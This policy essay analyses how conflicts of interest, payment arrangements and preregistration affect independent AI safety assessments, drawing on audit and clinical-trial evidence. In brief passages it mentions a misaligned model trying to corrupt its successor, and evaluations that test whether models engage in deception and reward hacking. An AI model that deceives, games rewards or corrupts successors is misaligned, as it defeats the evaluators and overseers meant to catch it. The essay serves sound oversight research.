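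Accenture's ties to Anthropic are much broader. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on the same day as the Forum's letter, states that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the testing of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

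Anthropic and Accenture were already partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group, training in its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a rollout of its coding tool to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. Anthropic called the rollout its largest deployment. The companies are also jointly developing products for banks, healthcare companies and public bodies.

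Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year. If Anthropic paid it $1 billion in fees over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of revenue. By this measure Accenture depends on its client less than almost any specialist assessor does. But Faculty, the Accenture unit doing the assessment, could depend on Anthropic heavily, and colleagues elsewhere in Accenture would find Claude harder to sell if Faculty reported that it was unsafe. The disclosure should therefore give the percentage for the assessing unit as well as the whole company, and include income from joint products.

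Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well pass that test. It fails the Forum's test, because a joint business group and a deployment of that size are surely "significant commercial business". If a regulator requires an "independent" assessor without specifying which definition applies, the developer can choose the one that suits it.

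METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks before the November report. According to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosures, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, and volunteered the job talks, which the question did not cover.

It's hard to say which way this conflict would bias METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. A job applicant might prefer a high figure because it makes the company look successful, or a low one because rapid progress worries regulators. The applicant's role matters too, since one person on such a small team could have drafted a few charts or settled the main estimate. METR's conflict policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, directs staff to record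 how people with conflicts contributed and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a reader would have trouble testing the answer.

### FrontierMath and late disclosure

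Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. The funding became widely known only in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong pointed it out and said mathematicians who had written problems for the test hadn't known about it.

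Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch had made a mistake in not negotiating harder to be open with the contributors. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He also said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set as a check.

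When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, and the two tests used different amounts of computing and different versions of the problem set, so this score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers. But anyone reading the December score needed to know that the company reporting it had paid for the problem set and seen much of it.

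A conflict that outsiders discover should usually lower trust more than one that the assessor discloses promptly. Suppose serious conflicts affect 10% of reliable assessors' projects and 20% of unreliable assessors' projects. Reliable assessors promptly disclose 80% of these conflicts, and unreliable ones disclose 20%. The likelihood ratio for a promptly disclosed conflict, comparing reliable with unreliable assessors, is 0.08/0.04, or 2. If outsiders are equally likely to uncover any hidden conflict, the ratio for one they uncover is 0.02/0.16, or 0.125. If the assessor initially has a 50% chance of being reliable, a promptly disclosed conflict raises that chance to 67%, and one that outsiders uncover lowers it to 11%.

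With these invented numbers, disclosing a serious conflict is good evidence that the assessor is generally trustworthy. The conflict may still have distorted this project, so readers should trust the firm somewhat more but check this result more carefully. If readers instead punish every disclosed tie, assessors will learn to disclose fewer.

### How disclosure changes advice

Telling people about a conflict can also make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. The estimators were paid more if they were accurate. Some advisers were also paid more if the estimate was accurate, while others were paid more if it was high. The experimenters told some estimators about this conflict but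 not others.

Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know of the conflict and about $24 when they did. After the warning, the estimators were more sceptical and went about $6 below the advice instead of about $3.30. But the extra $2.70 didn't make up for the extra $4 in the advice, so their estimates rose and they earned less money. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected and felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

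An AI assessor would find it hard to inflate a count of refusals in this way if anyone could check the count. It has more freedom in judging how serious a failure is or whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the coin experiment is a better guide to those judgements. The students also had no reputation to lose and no professional rules to follow.

Later experiments changed some of these conditions and found benefits. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict. More of them turned it down when they would have to disclose it, and the people they advised got better advice. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could also pay to punish an adviser. Sah (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased in medical settings, where advisers expect to put the patient first, but more biased in settings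 where such norms are weaker.

These results are reasonably consistent. Advisers who have to disclose a conflict may avoid it if they still can, but may exaggerate more if they can't. An AI assessor can drop a conflicted tester or refuse a side contract before the work begins, but once the report is ready it can do little except disclose the conflict. A regulator should therefore ask for the disclosure before the developer and the assessor sign a contract, and for an update at publication. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI carries out an early check of this sort. It approves the Transluce staff who will work on its premises and can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to screen for people with ties to a rival, but less reason to object to people who hope to work at OpenAI.

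The way people learn of a conflict also affects how they respond to it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that when an adviser admitted a conflict, people trusted the advice less but sometimes felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or people could decide in private. A procurement officer should probably read an assessor's disclosure before meeting its staff, and make the decision after they have left.

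### How much to discount a sponsored finding

Readers may also react too strongly to a disclosure, or let it affect the wrong judgement. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 responded. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, and each summary mentioned industry funding, government funding or no funding source. Physicians were rightly more willing to prescribe drugs from the more rigorous trials. But mentioning industry funding cut the odds of greater willingness to prescribe by about a third compared with not mentioning funding, whatever the trial's rigour. Physicians also rated the methods of industry-funded trials as less rigorous, even though the methods were the same whatever the funding statement.

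The physicians may have been partly right, even though this looks unfair to a careful trial. In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) analysed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often. Yet they did about as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants from knowing who receives which treatment.

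If 60% of independent studies favour a treatment, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 76% of sponsored ones do. So about a fifth of the favourable sponsored results (16 out of 76) are beyond what we would expect from the independent rate. Some of this excess may be innocent, because a company may pay for trials of only its most promising drugs. Some may come from choices that standard checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

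AI assessors make similar choices. They decide which harmful requests to try, how long to keep attacking a system and which settings to test, and each decision can look reasonable in the report. Nobody has measured a sponsorship effect for AI assessments, and the figure of 1.27 shouldn't be applied to them, because drug trials have regulators, registries and long-established methods. Who paid still matters, even when the method looks careful. Given the mismatch between results and conclusions, an easy precaution is to read the results before the assessor's summary and write down what they seem to show.

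### Reading the answers

A conflict of interest remains after it is disclosed, but readers can use the disclosure to work out which result the assessor had reason to want, and therefore which parts of the work need an outside check. Trusting every part of the report less by the same amount ignores this information, since the same conflict can matter a great deal for one part and hardly at all for another.

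Suppose an assessor reports that an agent refused 97 of 100 harmful requests, and discloses that the developer supplied 16% of the assessor's revenue and that the tester who scored the answers has applied for a job with the developer. If someone with no ties to either company rescored the same 100 answers and also counted 97 refusals, the job application would be unlikely to have biased the count. The revenue could still have affected which 100 requests the assessor chose. To check that, someone else would have to write new requests and run them on the same version of the agent.

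## Checking who chooses and pays the assessor

A developer that pays for an assessment has usually chosen the assessor too, and it can choose a different one next time. Disclosing the fee doesn't change this. Some assessors therefore cite an arrangement meant to reduce the developer's influence over them, such as a fee fixed in advance, money from a pooled fund or no fee at all. Brundage and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work. The best evidence comes from pollution auditing in India.

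### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a certified private firm, which had to visit three times, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports.

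These safeguards achieved little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but collecting and analysing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. So some auditors were presumably making up readings.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after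 the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors that they might. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors had apparently picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

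Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings from these auditors falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

We can convert these results into the miss rates used earlier if we assume that auditors hardly ever reported a clean plant as dirty. At plants that hired their own auditors, about 44% of the colleges' readings were over the limit, and auditors hid roughly 65% of these violations (29 out of 44). Under the new system they hid about 14%. Our invented miss rates were 70% for unreliable assessors and 10% for reliable ones. With the same assumptions as before about how common flaws are and how often sound systems fail, cutting the miss rate from 65% to 14% would lower the chance of a serious flaw after a pass from about 15% to under 4%.

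In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution when someone other than the company being audited had assigned and paid them. Their reliability therefore depended partly on the terms of the job. An AI assessor that did careful work for a government institute may be less careful when a developer hires it, so a regulator shouldn't rely on its good record from the earlier work without asking about the terms of the new job.

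Average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network that includes the study's authors, reports this as a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator seldom took severe action over small violations, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

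### Which part of the reform worked

The Gujarat study had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat readings. A developer that pays into a neutral fund but still picks its own assessor therefore can't cite Gujarat as evidence that this arrangement works.

One weaker clue is that reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonus began, though the researchers hadn't randomised the bonus. Another is that auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants outside the new system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

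Duflo and colleagues also explain why the parts probably depend on each other. If colleges repeat the readings but plants still choose their auditors, an auditor can profit from being known as lenient. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, the auditors can't afford to take the samples. If the fee is higher but nobody checks the readings, the auditor can keep the extra money or hand it back to the plant.

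Gujarat adopted much of this package statewide in 2015. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, lists random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academics, but no accuracy bonus. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials choose them. The plants still pay, though at a fixed rate, so the state evidently judged that who pays matters less than who picks the auditor and sets the price. That seems reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks could eventually collude with the auditors.

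### Enron and the research on consulting fees

A company still chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts, which is the arrangement that Gujarat dropped. For a long time, the company could also buy consulting from the same firm.

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, including about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to a U.S. Senate report of July 2002. Andersen had earned millions by helping to design some of the off-the-books deals that it then audited. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed the risks and decided to keep Enron as a client, estimating that fees could reach $100 million a year, as Fox News (2015) reported from documents that congressional investigators obtained. The next month, Andersen removed a senior partner from overseeing the Enron audit at Enron's request.

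The consulting fees were public. Multinational Monitor's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?* recounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had wanted to restrict such work but settled for making companies disclose what they paid. Several of Enron's directors thought the fees didn't matter. When a senator asked the chairman of the board's audit committee whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, the chairman answered, "They would not last very long if they did that."

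Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. By that measure, Andersen looked less dependent on Enron than many specialist AI assessors do on their clients. But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on it much more, and Accenture's Faculty unit may similarly depend heavily on Anthropic.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling several services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal auditing. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the act made a committee of the company's directors responsible for the hiring and required the lead partner to change every five years. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms periodically as well, but Congress didn't require this.

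Research on whether consulting fees make audits worse is mixed. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that didn't, using fees from 1995 to 2000. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for information systems or internal auditing, both of which the Act had banned. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had fewer corrections, possibly because the tax work taught the auditors something useful. Higher fees for miscellaneous other services were associated with more corrections. In *A Review of Archival Auditing Research*, DeFond and Zhang (2014) found little evidence that consulting fees generally harm audits, although the fees can make investors more suspicious.

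These findings don't contradict the Gujarat results. The studies compare companies that paid their auditors more or less for extra services, but all of those companies chose their own auditor, so any bias from that choice could have affected both groups. Corrections also reveal only the errors that somebody found.

The mixed evidence is a reason to ask what other service an AI assessor provides to the developer before disqualifying it. An assessor that also trains the developer's staff may not be much compromised, but one that tests safeguards it designed would have to report its own mistakes, as Andersen would have had to.

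### Inspecting the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC that inspects audit firms. Its staff review selected audits and look for cases where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest figures, which the PCAOB published on August 13.

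| Audit firm | Deficient audits, 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB reported deficiency rates of 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024 across all the firms it inspected, including many smaller ones. These figures don't describe audits in general, because the inspectors choose mostly risky ones. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

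The drop from 20% to 8% may not reflect a real improvement. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB might also have selected easier audits.

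But the inspector changed too. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, and the House of Representatives passed a proposal to abolish the PCAOB, which the Senate later removed. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports a 9.4% budget cut, to $362.1 million. Enforcement also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the chair left in July, and five under her acting successor. The post's author suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings the staff had proposed, but admits this is speculation because the law keeps the process confidential.

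Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. If its inspections found fewer problems each year, readers would need to know whether the assessors had improved or the inspector had become more lenient. The inspector could help readers tell by publishing how it selects assessments and how many findings it drops between its draft and final reports.

### Shopping for a favourable result

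A client that chooses its assessor can ask several and use the most favourable answer. In the bond market, where companies pay agencies to rate their debt, this is called ratings shopping. It can make published results misleading even if every assessor is honest.

The reliable assessor in the earlier example misses 10% of serious flaws. A developer with a flawed model could hire one such assessor, keep the fail confidential, and then try a second and a third. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Nearly all sound models also pass within three attempts, so out of 1,000 models, 200 of them flawed, about 54 flawed models and 800 sound ones get a pass. A model with a pass then has a 6.3% chance of a serious flaw, compared with 2.6% if developers get only one attempt. Because 6.3% is just above the 6.25% limit in the earlier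 example, the regulator would refuse approval even though it knows that all the assessors are reliable.

Shopping also gives assessors a reason to become less strict. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of rating agencies that fit this concern. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that differences between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake. Both studies are evidence that agencies favour paying clients, but neither shows how often companies shop.

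In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies under which companies would pay them upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the company disliked the rating. But a company can still pay for three opinions and publish only one.

An AI assessor can't confirm in its own disclosure that the developer didn't shop around for a favorable assessment, because it may not know who else the developer approached. The regulator should ask the developer to name every assessor that tested the model or gave a preliminary opinion, including those whose work stopped early.

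### Whether reputation is enough

The main argument for letting clients choose and pay is that an assessor's reputation is worth more than any single fee. A firm with hundreds of clients could lose them all by covering up for one. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation should work better in markets with a few large auditors, but they think American experience shows that it isn't enough without a regulator. Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, didn't drop Enron despite the risk of losing its other clients. Clients did leave, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

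Whether an assessor has a financial reason to report flaws depends largely on how likely it is to be caught hiding them. For example, an assessor might stand to lose a $400,000 contract if it reports a flaw, and $3 million of other business if someone discovers that it hid one. Hiding the flaw is then more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below about 13%. If an outside team repeated a random 20% of assessments and always found the flaw, reporting it would be more profitable. So rechecks may be useful partly because they give assessors more reason to protect their reputations.

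The Gujarat researchers also tested the argument directly. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at plants that had hired them in the ordinary way. Fifteen of the firms reported less pollution, on average, than the colleges found, but some were close to accurate and others were far off. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate firm also received about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers argue that cleaner plants hire accurate auditors to show the regulator that they have little to hide, while dirtier plants hire lenient ones.

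Reputation therefore kept some good auditors in business, but it didn't make the market honest, because clients would also pay for leniency. Even this limited benefit probably required a regulator that could tell good auditors from bad, and the head of Gujarat's pollution board said the board could. Shea Brown has said that clients can't tell which AI assessors are competent, which suggests that reputation is a weaker check in AI, at least for now.

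### Payment arrangements for AI

AI assessors currently get most of their money from developers and philanthropy. The table compares this with the main alternatives.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays a fixed fee | Pay that depends on the result | The hope of another contract, and shopping |
| Pooled fund chooses and pays | Fees from the developer, and most shopping | The fund's dependence on its contributors |
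| Third party assigns, developer pays a fixed fee | Shopping, and the developer's power to rehire | The developer's control over access |
| Insurer chooses and pays | Fees from the developer | The insurer's lack of interest in harm it doesn't cover |
| Buyer chooses and pays | Fees from the developer | The buyer's wish to justify its purchase |
| No fee, but free computing and access | Income from the developer | The wish to be invited back |

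*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different developer after a set period. The money would initially come from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked a report could threaten to stop paying, which would put the fund under the same pressure assessors face now. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The PCAOB already gets most of its budget from one, with $306 million due in 2026 from public companies and brokers, but its recent history shows that a government can put pressure on such a body too.

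Random assignment was easier in Gujarat than it would be for advanced AI. The plants needed routine measurements that dozens of certified firms could take, and more firms volunteered than the experiment could use. Perhaps only a handful of teams can judge whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator could still choose at random from a short list of qualified teams with no serious conflict of interest. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, since a new auditor needs time to learn how the client operates. An AI assessor with a longer assignment would worry less about being replaced, but it would also have more time to befriend the developer's staff.

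Brundage and colleagues think having insurers pay assessors deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $60 million or $6 billion. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance would need the support of strong liability laws, and that AI risks may be too widespread for insurers to handle the way they handle car accidents.

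An assessor hired by a buyer has less reason to please the developer, but the developer might give it access only to the public product. Each buyer may also wait for another to pay for the testing, particularly if the results will become public.

None of these arrangements includes repeat measurements, which may have produced much of the effect in Gujarat. For an AI system, the developer would have to keep the tested version available so that a second team could rerun a random share of the tests. Rerunning tests would work better for checking a count of refusals than a judgement about the remaining risk. A pay bonus for accuracy has the same limitation.

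The nonprofits METR and Transluce took no fee for their recent work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they could still lose their access over a harsh finding. Paying assessors through a pooled fund or an insurer wouldn't remove that risk if the developer could still turn its assessor away.

Plants in Gujarat had less freedom, since one that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were more likely to skip the audit when they hired their own auditors. A purely voluntary system for AI could miss the developers that most need assessing.

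A rule would remove an assessor's wish to be invited back only if it required developers to admit the assigned assessor for a fixed term and barred them from ending the term because of the assessor's findings. Without such a rule, readers should ask every assessor, paid or unpaid, who can end its access, how much notice they must give, and whether any developer has cut off or declined to renew its access after an unfavourable report.

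## Checking limitations stated before the results

An assessor that needs a developer's permission to test a system can rarely test everything it would like to, so every honest report has limits. It matters when the assessor stated them. Suppose a report says that an agent tested without internet access refused 97 of 100 harmful requests. If the assessor published that limit a month before the first test, readers know that the results didn't influence it. If the limit first appears in the report, the assessor may always have planned to test offline, or it may have tested the agent online, found that it failed and dropped those results.

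A limitation is equally true whether an assessor states it before or after seeing the results. But an assessor that has seen the results has a reason to mention only the convenient limitations. Before testing, it has little reason to do this, because it can't know whether a limitation will excuse a bad score or weaken a good one.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published sentence is true. Suppose, as before, that 20% of systems have a serious flaw. Suppose also that a flawed system passes any given test 30% of the time and a sound one passes 95% of the time. If the assessor names a single test in advance and the system passes it, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 20% to about 7%. If the assessor instead runs five such tests, with independent results, and reports only one that the system passed, the chance falls only to about 17%, because a flawed system will pass at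 least one of the five 83% of the time.

A plan made in advance matters mainly for passes and for anything the assessor reports as a rate. If an assessor happens to see an agent delete a customer's files during an unplanned test, the failure is still real, and the report should include it and mark it as unplanned.

### What to fix in advance

The entries in this table come from an invented plan for testing an agent that pays invoices.

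| Item | Example entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| System version | "The build of 3 March, with the tools and filters that customers get." | Testing a safer version than the one on sale |
| Access | "Ten working days, with the agent's full reasoning but not its training data." | Access that shrinks without readers knowing |
| Tests | "400 false invoices, 100 in each of four categories." | Dropping the category that went badly |
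| Threshold | "The agent passes if it pays no more than 8 of the 400." | Moving the pass mark |
| Stopping rule | "We stop after 400 invoices, whatever the results." | Stopping while the score looks good |
| What a pass will not show | "Whether the agent resists an attacker who has weeks to prepare." | Advertising the pass as broader than it is |
| Publication | "We publish all four scores within 60 days. The developer can remove trade secrets but not scores." | Leaving out a bad score |

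The stopping rule can decide the result. Suppose an agent refuses 90% of harmful requests in the long run, and the pass mark is 95%. If the assessor always sends 100 requests, the agent has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the assessor checks the score after every 20 requests and stops as soon as it reaches 95%, that chance rises to about 45%, because a lucky run of 20 is common.

Choosing which version to evaluate takes thought when the system is still in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. A plan that covers only the release version excludes such risks, and the assessor should state this in the plan.

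Assessors sometimes have to keep test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. They can still commit to the questions in advance by running the question file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publishing the code with a date. Changing even one question would produce a different code, so a regulator who later sees the file can confirm it hasn't changed. The other items in the table rarely need secrecy.

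### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Medicine has tried this on a large scale. Researchers register a clinical trial by entering its plan in a public database, including the primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Without a named outcome, they can measure many things and emphasise whichever improved. Even if a treatment affects none of ten independent outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

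*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two did. The main American trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and researchers had registered all the later trials.

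Other changes could also explain the difference. Ordinary care for heart disease improved over the same decades, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers may have found the most effective drugs early. Standards for running and reporting trials also rose. Since all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

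Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations for the drop. The later trials were no less likely to compare the treatment with a placebo, and industry sponsorship didn't predict the result. Most usefully, they found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in nearly half of the trials, close to the earlier rate of 57%. So registration probably explains a good part of the drop, though nobody can say how much.

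Researchers don't always follow the plans they register. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against their registered plans or earlier protocols. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying so. Goldacre's team judged that 58 papers needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each. The journals published 23 of the letters, typically after more than three months.

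Some trial authors and journal editors disputed these judgements, and some of the changes may have been harmless. But the journals had all endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. The plans were usually easy to find online, but reviewers and editors evidently hadn't routinely compared them with the papers. Authors did better on primary outcomes, which readers are more likely to look up.

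Psychology journals have tried a stricter system called registered reports. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The reviewers then check the finished paper against the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

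This comparison has weaknesses. Researchers may choose registered reports when they doubt a hypothesis, and more than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often out of scepticism. Still, about half of those that tested something new had positive results, far below the 96% for ordinary studies. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with guaranteed publication, so the gap partly reflects ordinary studies that failed and were never published.

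Together, these studies suggest that a public plan helps most when someone has the job of comparing it with the report. A regulator that requires AI assessors to register their plans should therefore also pay someone to make that comparison.

### HireVue's narrow audit

An early AI audit shows what can happen when nobody publicly sets the scope. HireVue sells software that scores job applicants, partly from recorded video interviews. In January 2021 it announced that O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a commercial assessor, had audited its work, and quoted the auditor as finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

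Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution wrote that the audit didn't support such a broad conclusion. The auditor had looked at one use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and hadn't examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked HireVue for. The company said at the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis.

The audit may have been sound, but readers of the announcement had no earlier document to compare it with. If the auditor had published a plan beforehand to examine only the ready-made assessments for early-career hiring, a journalist could have quickly noticed the difference. The auditor could also have objected more easily to its client's publicity.

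### Transluce's terms at OpenAI

The nonprofit Transluce published the terms of its pilot at OpenAI on November 13, 2026, about three weeks before its staff were due to start. The terms are a good but incomplete model for commercial assessors.

Over six weeks, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the raw reasoning that the models write before answering. They can also review selected tests, many records from earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

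OpenAI pays no fee. It approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and can redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the committee will get a complete copy.

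The most important limit is that Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models. If it found serious deception in the internal model and none in the released ones, its public report could cover only the released ones. Without advance notice of this limit, readers might reasonably assume that an assessor with access to the internal model would have mentioned a problem, and so mistake silence about that model for good news.

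The promise to list refused requests is also valuable because readers can check the report for the list and see whether Transluce kept its word. Almost any report could have satisfied a vaguer promise to "be transparent about access."

The terms cover access and publication much better than testing, though, when compared with the table above. Transluce named a general subject, but no specific tests and no threshold for deciding that OpenAI's evaluations are good enough. The pilot ends after six weeks, which leaves open how many tests Transluce will run. Some of this is reasonable, since its staff couldn't design detailed tests of documents they hadn't seen. They could still write a second, dated plan after a week of reading and before running any tests.

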